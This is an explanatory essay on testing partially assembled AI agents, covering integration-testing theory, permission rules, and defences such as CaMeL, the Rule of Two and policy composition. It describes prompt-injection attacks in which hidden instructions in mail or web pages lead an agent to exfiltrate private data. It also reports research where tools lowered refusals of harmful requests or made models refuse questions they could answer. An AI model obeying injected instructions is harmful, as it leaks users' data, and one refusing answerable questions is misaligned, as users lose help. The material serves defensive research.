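# Testing partially assembled AI agents as tools and permissions are added

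## What an AI agent is built from, and how engineers test a system as they assemble it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or book a flight. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how an agent's model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result can go back to the model as text. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, likewise defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. From here on, *scaffold* means everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory, planning procedure and permission rules.

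Developers usually add tools and permissions one at a time. A company might start with a chatbot, connect it to the company's documents a month later, and let it act on customer accounts by the end of the year. At each step, somebody has to decide whether the earlier safety tests are still valid.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way.

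1. The scaffold puts together a prompt, which holds general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the permissions and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and gives it inputs.
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt.
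4. The model reads the lengthened prompt and produces its next output. The cycle repeats until that output is an answer to the user.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant with access to a mailbox when the budget meeting is. The model first calls a mail-search tool with the words "budget meeting". The scaffold runs the search and adds the three messages it finds to the model's input. The model reads the question again, along with the messages, and answers that the meeting is on Thursday. A longer task may take hundreds of tool calls.

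Everything the model reads at a given step is its *context*. The employee's question, the mail and the company's rules all arrive there as text. Codex labels each item with a role that indicates how much weight it should have, but the label doesn't enforce that weight. If someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, the model may follow them as if its user had given them. This is called *prompt injection*, and it is a large part of why adding a harmless-looking tool for reading things can affect safety.

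### What each component adds

A *component* is a separable part of the agent. Tools are the most familiar kind. The model normally sees a *tool specification*, text that describes what the tool does and how to call it, rather than the tool's code. In the coding agent from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), each specification has a name, a list of typed inputs and a plain-language description.

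An agent needs memory because the model retains nothing between queries. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) separates short-term memory, the record of the current task, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions in a database or similar store. Long-term memory is the bigger change for a tester because the agent's behavior in one session can depend on what it saved in an earlier one.

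A planning procedure has the model list steps and work through them. It can be a small addition. In Codex, part of it is just another tool, which updates a written task plan. But planning lets the agent take more steps before anyone checks the result, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that mistakes can propagate and compound over many steps.

Unlike the other components, permissions give the model no new ability. A *permission* is a rule about what the agent may do and whether a person must approve it, and software outside the model enforces it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three kinds of rule. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule pauses it until a person confirms, and an allow rule lets it through. The program checks them in that order and applies the first that matches. Instructions in the prompt can influence what the model attempts but cannot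 override these rules.

Permissions are not entirely separate from the model, however. Codex also describes its permissions in the prompt, and when a user changes the approval setting mid-conversation, it adds a message with the new rules. Widening a permission can therefore change both what the software allows and what the model's prompt contains. Safeguards may also cover only some tools. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex, a restricted area for running commands, applies only to Codex's own command-line tool. Tools from outside suppliers must provide their own safeguards, so a developer who adds one cannot assume that the sandbox covers it.

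### An office assistant in six stages

An invented but ordinary example will make the testing problem concrete. A company builds an assistant for its office staff in six stages.

| Stage | Addition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: the model alone | It answers questions and drafts text |
| 2 | Reading mail | Private messages, and text written by outsiders, enter the context |
| 3 | Fetching web pages | Text from anyone on the internet enters the context |
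| 4 | Memory | Material from one session can affect later ones |
| 5 | Multi-step plans | It carries out long tasks with no person checking each step |
| 6 | Permission to send mail without asking | Messages leave without an employee's approval |

Until stage 6, an employee must approve every message before it goes out. An instruction hidden in a web page might spoil a draft at stage 3, but the employee has a chance to notice. At stage 6, the same instruction might lead the agent to send the draft to a stranger.

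Each of the five additions is either on or off. A *configuration* is one particular set of components and permissions, running with one particular model, so the number of configurations for a single model is

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2^5 = 32.

The six stages cover only six of the 32 possible combinations of additions. Some of the other 26 are sensible products. For example, the legal department might want mail and memory but no web access. A sixth addition would double the number of combinations to 64, and ten in total would make it 1,024. Replacing the model resets the number of tested combinations to zero.

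### Four kinds of test

Engineers had to test partly built systems long before agents existed, and they classify tests by how much of the system is present. A *component test*, which textbooks call a unit or module test, exercises one part on its own. For the office assistant, that could mean running the mail reader with no model attached, or questioning the model alone in a chat window. An *integration test* exercises two or more parts together. A *system test* checks the whole system against its requirements.

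A *regression test* is a test that engineers repeat after a change to see whether something that worked has broken. *Testing-and-Integration*, a set of notes for the university course SWEN90006, recommends rerunning the whole test suite after any change, because a change in one part can affect others in ways that are hard to predict.

Integration tests exist because parts that work can still fail together. The standard example is the Mars orbiter that NASA lost in 1999. According to BYU's course slides, one module used English units and another used metric. *Integration and Component-based Software Testing*, by Anderson, Pezzè and Young, describes another case, in the Apache web server. One function discarded its reference to a data structure without freeing the memory. The error was not obvious in the code because the structure was defined and created in another part of the program. The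 server leaked memory slowly, or quickly if an attacker exploited the fault, and component tests had almost no chance of finding it.

Agents have faults of this type too. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes a coding agent whose tools accepted relative file paths, which give a file's location starting from the current folder. The model made mistakes with these paths after the agent had moved to another folder. The engineers changed the tools to require full paths, and the model then used them without error. Testing the file tools alone, or the model in chat, would probably not have revealed the fault.

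### The order of assembly

If parts can fail together, it matters when engineers join them. The crudest approach is to join everything at once, which textbooks call big-bang integration. When the system fails, it is hard to tell which part or connection caused the failure. Anderson and colleagues call the method "extreme and desperate" and say its one merit is that it needs no stand-ins for missing parts. Myers (2012), in *The Art of Software Testing*, lists the need for more stand-ins among its drawbacks. The two accounts conflict only because they describe different practices. In Myers's version, engineers test every module in isolation before joining them, while in the version Anderson and colleagues describe, they test nothing until the end.

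Myers prefers incremental testing, where engineers add one module to those they have already tested and then test again. This reveals mismatches between modules sooner and makes their source easier to find. If the system breaks, the last piece added is a good place to start looking. BYU's slides go further and say that piece caused the problem, but a new piece can also expose an existing fault in an older one.

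Engineers can assemble a system incrementally from the bottom up or from the top down. Bottom-up assembly begins with the parts that call no others. Because their callers do not exist yet, engineers write *test drivers*, small programs that supply inputs and collect the outputs. Top-down assembly begins with the controlling part and replaces the parts below it with *stubs*, which simulate parts that are missing or too risky to use in a test.

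Drivers are mostly easy to write, but bottom-up integration reaches the higher levels last, and Nielsen points out in *Test Integration Strategies* that the main design problems tend to be there. There is also no working program until engineers add the final module, so the whole system gets less testing than any of its parts.

Top-down assembly has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. According to Bucknell University's handbook, it finds major flaws earlier, but engineers rarely test a module thoroughly right after integrating it. The tests also depend heavily on the stubs. If a stub returns nothing meaningful, the part above it will fail even if that part is correct, and Myers warns that a fixed, "wired-in" reply is often not enough either. *Integration Testing* (Anderson, 2011) adds that the right behaviour for a stub is harder to determine the deeper it sits in the system, and that engineers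 may need to check the real part against the stub when it arrives.

| Order | Stand-ins | Faults found early | Faults found late |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, after component tests | Drivers and stubs | Those inside single parts | Every mismatch between parts, all together and hard to trace |
| Bottom-up | Drivers | Those in low-level parts and the connections between them | Design errors and faults in the controlling part |
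| Top-down | Stubs | Design errors and faults in the controlling part | Those in low-level parts, and any that the stubs concealed |

The model controls an agent because its output determines which tools run. Bottom-up testing of the office assistant would start with a driver that calls the mail reader, the web fetcher and the memory store with prepared inputs. These tests would quickly reveal faults in the tools, such as a mail reader that drops attachments or a send function that works without the required approval. They could not show whether the model will forward a confidential message to someone who asks politely, because the model is not yet connected. In top-down testing, engineers can connect the model to a fake inbox of invented mail on the first day. They then learn early how the model behaves, but only later how it handles the real inbox, with its 4,000-line email threads.

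The company's plan is closer to top-down, because the model comes first. It also leaves the most dangerous permission, unsupervised sending, until last. That order is cautious for a release but not obviously the best for testing. Anderson and colleagues describe a strategy that starts with the riskiest modules so that any problems are found as early as possible. For the assistant, that would mean letting it send mail freely from the start, to a simulated mail server that delivers nothing.

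### Two ways an agent differs from ordinary software

All this advice rests on two assumptions that hold less well for agents: a program gives the same output when run twice, and its parts affect each other only through some traceable connection, such as a call or shared data.

An agent's score can change when the same test is repeated. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 software-repair tasks, repeating each setting ten times for a total of 60,000 runs. Nothing changed between repeats, yet the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best repeat and the worst. Even with deliberate randomness in word choice turned off, one model scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in the same scaffold, because of rounding, the way servers group requests, and similar details. Runs often diverged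 within the first few percent of their text. Because an agent works in a loop, a slightly different early step can lead to a different tool call, and the model then reads a different result.

Average scores also don't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. One agent in the same experiment solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports similar variation in whether agents finish at all, with 42% of the combinations of task and configuration reaching completion in some repeated runs but not in others.

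These measurements are of ability, but the same arithmetic applies to safety. If the office assistant leaks a confidential message in one run out of fifty, ten test runs will show no leak about 82% of the time (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). Ordinary software can be erratic too, but engineers generally treat that as a defect and try to remove it. With an agent, they have to repeat the test, and they need even more runs to tell two versions apart.

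The other assumption fails because the model reads the specifications of its own tools. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) states the mechanism exactly: the model conditions its output on the request and on the available tool descriptions. With n tools, whose descriptions are d1 to dn, the chance of a given output is

P(output | request, d1, …, dn).

Adding a tool adds its description to the input that the model's output probabilities are conditioned on. Those probabilities can then shift even if the model never calls the tool.

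Adding a tool can make a model fail questions it could already answer. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 easy factual questions and put them to six models, first with no tool and then with a related tool that the question did not need, such as a place-data lookup for a geography question. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. The worst case was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. It could identify an anemometer with no tool, but when a weather tool was available it replied that it could only provide weather information. The losses were greatest where the tool's function was closest to the question, which fits the paper's suggestion that models treat a tool's scope as a limit on what they may answer.

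GPT-OSS 20B lost only about one percentage point and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing, so the effect is far from universal. A single sentence of extra instruction also recovered most of the missing answers. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the drop may not indicate much about current ones. The result is still strong evidence that adding a tool can change a model's answers, since the question stayed the same and only the available tool changed. The influence also extends beyond trivia. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that exposing tools was enough to lower refusals of harmful requests in all eight models they tested.

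Adding the web fetcher at stage 3 could therefore change how the office assistant handles mail, even on a day when it fetches no pages. A driver that tests the fetcher alone cannot detect this, because it runs without the model that would receive the fetcher's specification. The engineers also cannot rule out any of the 32 configurations just because two tools never call each other, since both tools' specifications are in the same context.

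Developers and researchers draw different conclusions about what to test and when. Four positions cover most of the disagreement:

- Developers should check each part on its own and restrict how the parts may combine, so that the dangerous combinations never arise.
- Only tests of the complete agent are worth relying on, because its behaviour comes from the model and the whole scaffold working together.
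- Developers should repeat the safety tests after every addition, because any addition can break something that worked before.
- Developers should put the agent into real use with narrow permissions and widen them gradually as its record builds up.

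## The case for checking the parts and restricting how they combine

People who favour testing the parts argue, reasonably, that most of the office assistant's 32 configurations don't need a test. If software outside the model makes the dangerous ones impossible, engineers can test that software and skip the configurations it rules out, because they never run.

The reply is most convincing for prompt injection, where tests of the model are weakest. A test suite contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, and a real attacker can keep inventing new ones. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes how Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to each defence. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of these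 defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Vendors sell filters that supposedly catch 95% of attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade", since attackers will look for the other 5%.

Component tests alone would not be enough. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, cite an automated search for faults in 20 open-source agent applications. The search confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which needed more than one tool. The position therefore depends on restricting how the parts combine.

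### From the parts to the whole

The formal version of the argument is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which *Compositional specification in rewriting logic* (2019) traces to work by Pnueli in 1985. Engineers give each part a guarantee that holds if its surroundings meet a stated assumption. If they can show that the other parts meet that assumption, the guarantee holds for the whole system.

Suppose the company wants this property, P: no confidential text leaves the company without an employee's approval. It builds two pieces of software outside the model. A labeller marks text as confidential, and every outgoing request has to pass through a gate. Let A be the condition that every outgoing request containing confidential text carries the label. In the notation of *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that component M ensures P whenever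 its environment satisfies A. The engineers establish two facts:

- ⟨A⟩ gate ⟨P⟩: if the labels are right, the gate lets no confidential text out without approval.
- ⟨true⟩ labeller ⟨A⟩: the labels are always right, with no further condition.

The labeller and the gate together therefore ensure P. If they didn't, confidential text would leave without approval in some run. Because the labeller takes part in every run, the text would be correctly labelled. The gate would then have let out a correctly labelled request without approval, which contradicts the first fact. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves a general version of the rule in the same way.

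This proof does not depend on the model, so P holds even if the model misunderstands the user or obeys a hidden instruction. The company can also replace the model without redoing the proof, whereas test results for the old model's behaviour would no longer apply.

Establishing the two facts is the hard part. The gate must cover every way data can leave, including ones that don't look like sending. The labeller must recognise confidential material even after the model has paraphrased it, which a search for matching words can't do reliably. The rule also doesn't support circular reasoning, so the proof fails if the labeller works only when the gate does, because the second fact then needs a condition of its own.

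*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies the method to agents' tool calls. In its refund example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. The software turns each contract into a small state machine that can check a call before it runs. It also distinguishes a broken assumption from a broken guarantee, so engineers know whether to investigate the policy service or the agent.

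Parts that fail occasionally can still give a useful bound. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks, where each layer's guarantee supplies the next one's assumption. If each guarantee holds in 99% of cases, all three hold in at least 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 97%, even if the failures are related. This bound is reasonable for accidents but much less reassuring against an attacker, who can search for failures in the remaining 3% and exploit them every time. Bensalem and colleagues also list estimating these probabilities, and their drift once the agent is in use, as open problems.

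### Least privilege and the lethal trifecta

Under the *principle of least privilege*, each part gets only the access its job requires. The office assistant's mail reader needs only to read one employee's mailbox, so its credentials shouldn't let it read anyone else's or send anything.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents preserve this and four other long-standing principles of computer security, such as isolation between programs. Their benchmark, SafeClawArena, has 406 attack tasks. They ran it on three versions of OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on the user's computer, with five models each. Some of the attacks used malicious plugins, which are add-on code that runs inside the agent's main program with all of its privileges. These attacks always succeeded on the two versions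 without extra hardening, whichever model was in use, and never succeeded on SeClaw, the hardened version.

This result strongly supports the position. A plugin's code runs without passing through the model, so a better-behaved model can't stop it, but a restriction outside the model can. But SeClaw doesn't load such plugins at all, so its users lose the useful ones too.

Limiting each tool separately still leaves dangerous combinations of tools. Willison named the best-known combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent find private data and send it out. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read issues posted by strangers, access private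 code repositories and publish changes.

The office assistant acquires two of the three parts of the trifecta at stage 2, because mail is private and anyone can send it. The web fetcher adds the third, a way to send data out, at stage 3. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, because the request itself can carry data. A hidden instruction could have the assistant fetch an address on the attacker's site with the text of a private message added to the end. This could happen even though an employee must approve every outgoing email until stage 6.

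Of the 32 configurations, 16 include mail, and 12 of those also include web access, unsupervised sending or both. A rule against the trifecta applies to these 12. As long as no mail has reached the other 20 through memory, they can't leak mail by this route, even if the model follows every malicious instruction it reads.

In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

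- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, such as a person's approval. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, such as deleting files or making payments, which can do damage without leaking anything.

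Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email bot, and the same options would suit the office assistant. It could read mail only from trusted senders. It could write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. For web access, Meta suggests limiting requests to web addresses from trusted sources, which would block those an attacker tricks the agent into constructing. An agent can also change configuration during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently disable outside communication before opening internal files. Developers can apply these restrictions without estimating how often the model falls for an attack, and such estimates have proved unreliable.

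### Merging the policies of several tools

A rule with three properties is easy to apply by hand. A company with 32 tools and several levels of secrecy needs something more mechanical. Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built the Dynamic Security Control Compositor for this purpose. Each tool comes with a written policy that covers the sensitivity of the data it handles, whether that data may leave the organisation, and which way the tool moves data. The policy also lists the network zones where the tool may run, the longest session it allows, and its settings for standard security controls. Before a session starts, the program merges the policies of all the requested tools:

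1. It looks for contradictions. If one policy bans external transmission and another explicitly permits operation on the public internet, the program rejects the set.
2. For each security control, it keeps the strictest setting that any tool declares. The settings run from ALLOW through RESTRICT to DENY, and a single DENY outweighs any number of ALLOWs.
3. It merges the data rules. The session takes the highest sensitivity of any tool, any ban on external transmission covers every tool, and only the network zones common to all the tools remain. The program rejects the set if no zone is left, or if a tool that sends data out would share a session with confidential data or data under a ban.
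4. It compares the results of steps 2 and 3. If the session handles anything above public data, includes a tool that sends data out, and has a DENY on a control that governs such flows, the program rejects the set.

Here is how it would treat the office assistant at stage 3, with invented but plausible policies:

| Policy field | Mail reader | Web fetcher | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Confidential | Public | Confidential |
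| Direction of data | Internal only | Outbound | Includes an outbound tool |
| Network zones | Office | Office, internet | Office |
| Longest session | 24 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |

The program rejects this pair. In its default mode, every tool needs clearance for the session's highest sensitivity level, and the web fetcher has clearance only for public data. A "taint" mode drops that requirement, but the program still rejects the pair because it combines confidential data with an outbound tool.

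Adding a tool can only tighten the merged policy. Write C₁ to Cₙ for the sensitivity levels of n tools and C₀ for that of the starting data. The session's level is

C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ).

With one more tool, the level becomes max(C, Cₙ₊₁), which can't be lower than C. An extra tool also can't lift a ban, enlarge the set of shared zones or lengthen the session, so adding tools can't make a rejected set acceptable. Once the program has rejected mail reading with web fetching, the company can rule out all eight configurations that contain both.

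A set of tools can fail approval even when every pair in it passes. Suppose three tools may run in zones A and B, B and C, and A and C, respectively. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three. The program therefore has to check the whole set, not just the pairs. This check takes little compute because it compares policies without running a model. Schneider and colleagues checked all 4,960 sets of three from their catalogue of 32 tools, whereas running an agent even once with each set would be a large project.

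The merged policy covers what the tools may handle, but not what the agent will open, so the program also keeps a running sensitivity label for the session. The label rises whenever the agent reads something more sensitive than anything before it, and it never falls. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent reads public documents, queries confidential salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The program blocks the upload and ends the session without checking whether the file contains any salaries, because everything the agent produces after that query counts as confidential. This solution to the paraphrasing problem is crude, but it is sound if the original label is right.

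Restricting how tools combine blocks a lot of work. The 32 tools share 16 policies. In the default mode, the program rejected 79.2% of the pairs of policies and 95.5% of the sets of three. In taint mode, it rejected 42.5% and 60.5%. The email-sending policy was incompatible with every other policy in the default mode, which ruled out an assistant that both reads and sends mail. Schneider and colleagues suggest refining policies that are too coarse, or splitting long jobs into shorter chains. If a job is split, the second chain must receive the label of the first chain's output. Otherwise, confidential text enters the second chain as public, because the starting level C₀ defaults to public.

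Schneider and colleagues point out that these rejection rates depend heavily on how sensitivity levels were assigned in the catalogue. They didn't measure how many real jobs an agent could still finish or how many real attacks the system stopped. The experiment shows that a program can check combinations exhaustively, but not that anyone would want to use the restricted agent.

Schneider and colleagues also conclude that a reviewer need only assess what each new tool adds, without auditing the entire chain again. This seems too strong. Each new tool is sure to tighten the restrictions, but it also expands what the agent can do, and the merged policy has no field for how the tool's specification affects the model.

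### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, restricts how data flows inside the agent without changing its set of tools. It builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the work between a privileged model, which sees the user's request and plans the tool calls, and a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted material but can't call any tools.

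In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a user asking an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a short program that gets the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. It writes the program before either model reads the email, so an instruction hidden in the email can't add a step.

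The hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this flaw. CaMeL deals with it by running the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, and a policy can require the user's approval before anything goes to an unfamiliar address.

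In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested this separation on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file, discover that it needs another and get it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that step. The experiments ran without any policies on where data may go, so they measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

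On a separate set of prompt injection tests, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues advise against concluding that strong models no longer need the protection, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak. The record of the 12 broken defences supports this advice. The decision is still awkward for developers, who can measure the 13 points they lose with CaMeL but not the protection it gives against attacks that nobody has written yet.

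The same trade-off is explicit in another set of defensive designs. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes the paper proposing them, which states that the patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A company that wants an assistant to sort mail and draft replies may lose nothing.

### What the rules miss

A rule can forbid only the dangers that somebody has described, and both versions of the trifecta missed some. Willison's version covered data theft, and Meta broadened it four months later to include changes of state. Within days, Willison updated *New prompt injection papers* to object that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input plus the power to change state as safe, even though that combination can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent that reads web pages and edits the company's public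 website could deface the site on a stranger's instructions.

Developers could instead list the combinations they allow and forbid the rest, which is closer to least privilege. That helps with combinations they didn't anticipate, but they can still overlook a risky property of a familiar tool. In one group of Niu and colleagues' attacks, a harmless request leads the agent to read its own log file, which contains passwords. Someone writing a policy could easily forget that the log is private data. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, also work out an agent's risk from the risks of its components. They still attack the complete agent in a sandbox to look for further risks, because they consider the interactions hard to predict.

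Labels can be wrong too. Under Schneider and colleagues' scheme, a tool's developers write its policy and have an incentive to make it permissive, so a central security team sets minimum levels and audits the results. CaMeL's labels come from software, but Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the interpreter can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a lawsuit. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, although it depends on what the email said. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that several features of Python make strong guarantees about information flow difficult, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one protected agent calls another.

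Each of these breaks an assumption of the earlier proof. The logic remains valid, but the labeller doesn't do what the second fact requires. Engineers can find this out only by testing the safeguards in place. Niu and colleagues compared SeClaw with ordinary OpenClaw on the attacks that each safeguard should stop. The safeguard for memory lowered attack success by only one percentage point, and the one that screens incoming text lowered it by only six.

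The last objection is that an agent can do harm with actions it is allowed to take. It is the hardest to answer because it applies even when every rule works. Meta says the Rule of Two doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. CaMeL stops an email from adding steps to a plan, but the email can still determine which planned branch runs. For example, if the plan is to send a contract once the client has accepted, a forged acceptance would cause the agent to send it.

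Restrictions can change which permitted action causes harm. SeClaw replaced free-form notifications with a tool call that has required fields. Niu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been leaving passwords out of its free-form messages, now put them in the fields. Its failure rate on hidden instructions in documents rose from 58% to 71%, while GPT-5.4's overall failure rate on the same platform fell from 69.7% to 21.9%. Both models had the same safeguard, so no one could have predicted either result by testing it without the model.

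Human approval is supposed to catch what the rules let through, but people who have to approve everything tend to stop reading. Meta mentions users who blindly confirm warnings, and Willison reports that CaMeL's developers worry about the same fatigue. The office assistant's safest-looking configurations rely on this check. With mail, memory and planning but no web access, the assistant satisfies the rule against the trifecta, and an employee approves every message. It can still draft a reply that quotes one customer's prices to another, and an employee tired of approving messages may well send it.

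## The case that only the complete agent can be tested

The office assistant can quote one customer's prices to another even when each of its parts works correctly. The mail reader finds the right message, the memory store returns what it saved, and the approval gate waits for an employee's click. More tests of each part wouldn't reveal the problem. People who think developers should rely only on tests of the complete agent have this kind of failure in mind. Their argument is older than AI agents, and its most exact versions come from software testing, computer security and accident research.

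### Good tests of the parts can miss the combination

An *adequacy criterion* is a rule for deciding when engineers have tested a program enough. Path coverage, for example, requires the tests to take every route through the program. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) proposed eight axioms for such criteria. One of them, *anticomposition*, requires that, for some programs P and Q, a set of tests is adequate for P, and P's outputs on those tests are adequate tests for Q, but the original set is not adequate for P followed by Q.

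In Weyuker's example, P outputs 0 if its input is below 11 and 1 otherwise. Q outputs 0 if its input is 0 and 1 otherwise. The inputs 10 and 11 take both routes through P, and P's outputs, 0 and 1, take both routes through Q. The joined program nominally has 2 × 2 = 4 routes, but the tests take only two of them.

As it happens, no input can ever take the other two, so no fault could be hiding there. It's easy to build a case where one could. Suppose a simple mail program handles each message in two steps:

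- P: if the sender is outside the company, address the reply externally; otherwise, address it internally.
- Q: if the message asks for prices, attach the internal price list; otherwise, attach nothing.

| Message | P | Q | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider asks about opening hours | External reply | No attachment | Harmless |
| A colleague asks for prices | Internal reply | Price list | Harmless |
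| An outsider asks for prices | External reply | Price list | Leak |

Together, the opening-hours message and the colleague's request take both routes through each step, and nothing goes wrong. Only the outsider's request for prices exposes the leak. Ten such steps would have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of routes, yet two well-chosen tests could still take both routes through every step.

Anticomposition doesn't hold for every criterion. If engineers only want each branch of the code to run at least once, tests that achieve this for P and Q in turn also achieve it for the joined program. The axiom also rests on Weyuker's argument, not on data about how often faults occur. She argues that without it, engineers could stop after testing the lowest-level modules and never test how they fit together.

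Another of her axioms, *antidecomposition*, should worry people who test only the complete agent. A program may contain a sorting routine but always give it data that are already sorted. Even thorough tests of that program barely test the routine. The same problem applies to the assistant's approval gate. If the model never tries to send mail without approval during the tests, those tests provide no evidence that the gate would stop it, and a later model might try.

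### Secure parts can leak when connected

Proving each part secure, which is much stronger than testing it, may not be enough either. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied systems that handle both secret and public information. *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, gives the key example in full. Here, a system is secure if nothing the public sees can rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

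System A sends and receives some number of secret messages. It then announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" according to how many there were. This leaks nothing about the secret messages A received. A can send secret messages of its own at any time, so either word is consistent with any secret inputs. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" from elsewhere instead of announcing it.

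When the two systems are connected, each receives the other's secret messages, and A's "stop" goes to B. Every secret message between them adds one to both counts. If no secret message arrives from anywhere else, the counts match and both systems announce the same word. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", the public learns that a secret message came in from outside. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

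McCullough looked for a stricter definition of security that would still hold when systems were connected, rather than concluding that engineers must test everything together. Under *restrictiveness*, a secret input may not change anything that affects what the system later shows the public. System B fails this requirement because a secret message just before "stop" changes its count. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) showed that restrictive systems form a restrictive whole when connected, so engineers can check the parts for restrictiveness separately. Assume-guarantee reasoning also relies on choosing properties that carry over from the parts to the whole.

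It helps less when one of the parts is a language model. Any text in the model's context can influence anything it writes afterwards, so a model that reads both secret and public material almost certainly isn't restrictive. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved that a related property still holds when parts are connected, as long as there is no feedback between them. But an agent has feedback, because every tool result goes back to the model. The paper also gives a method for systems with feedback, but it requires a guarantee about each part, and nobody has one for the model.

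### Safety depends on the surroundings

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that it is meaningless to ask whether a part is safe without saying where it will be used. A gun is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, engineers can measure a valve's reliability, the probability that it meets its specification, on a workbench, but whether the valve is safe depends on the rest of the plant. Leveson therefore calls safety an *emergent property*, one that exists only at the level of the whole.

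One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The touchdown sensors in its landing legs could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the software accepted the signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. The investigators found compelling evidence that the software then shut down the descent engines too early, though they had no flight data to confirm it. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) adds that the false signals were a known feature of the sensors. Neither the software requirements nor the test plans accounted for them.

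*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, applies the same view to AI. It treats the thing under test as a combination of model, harness (roughly, the scaffold) and environment. A result for one combination is not a result for another.

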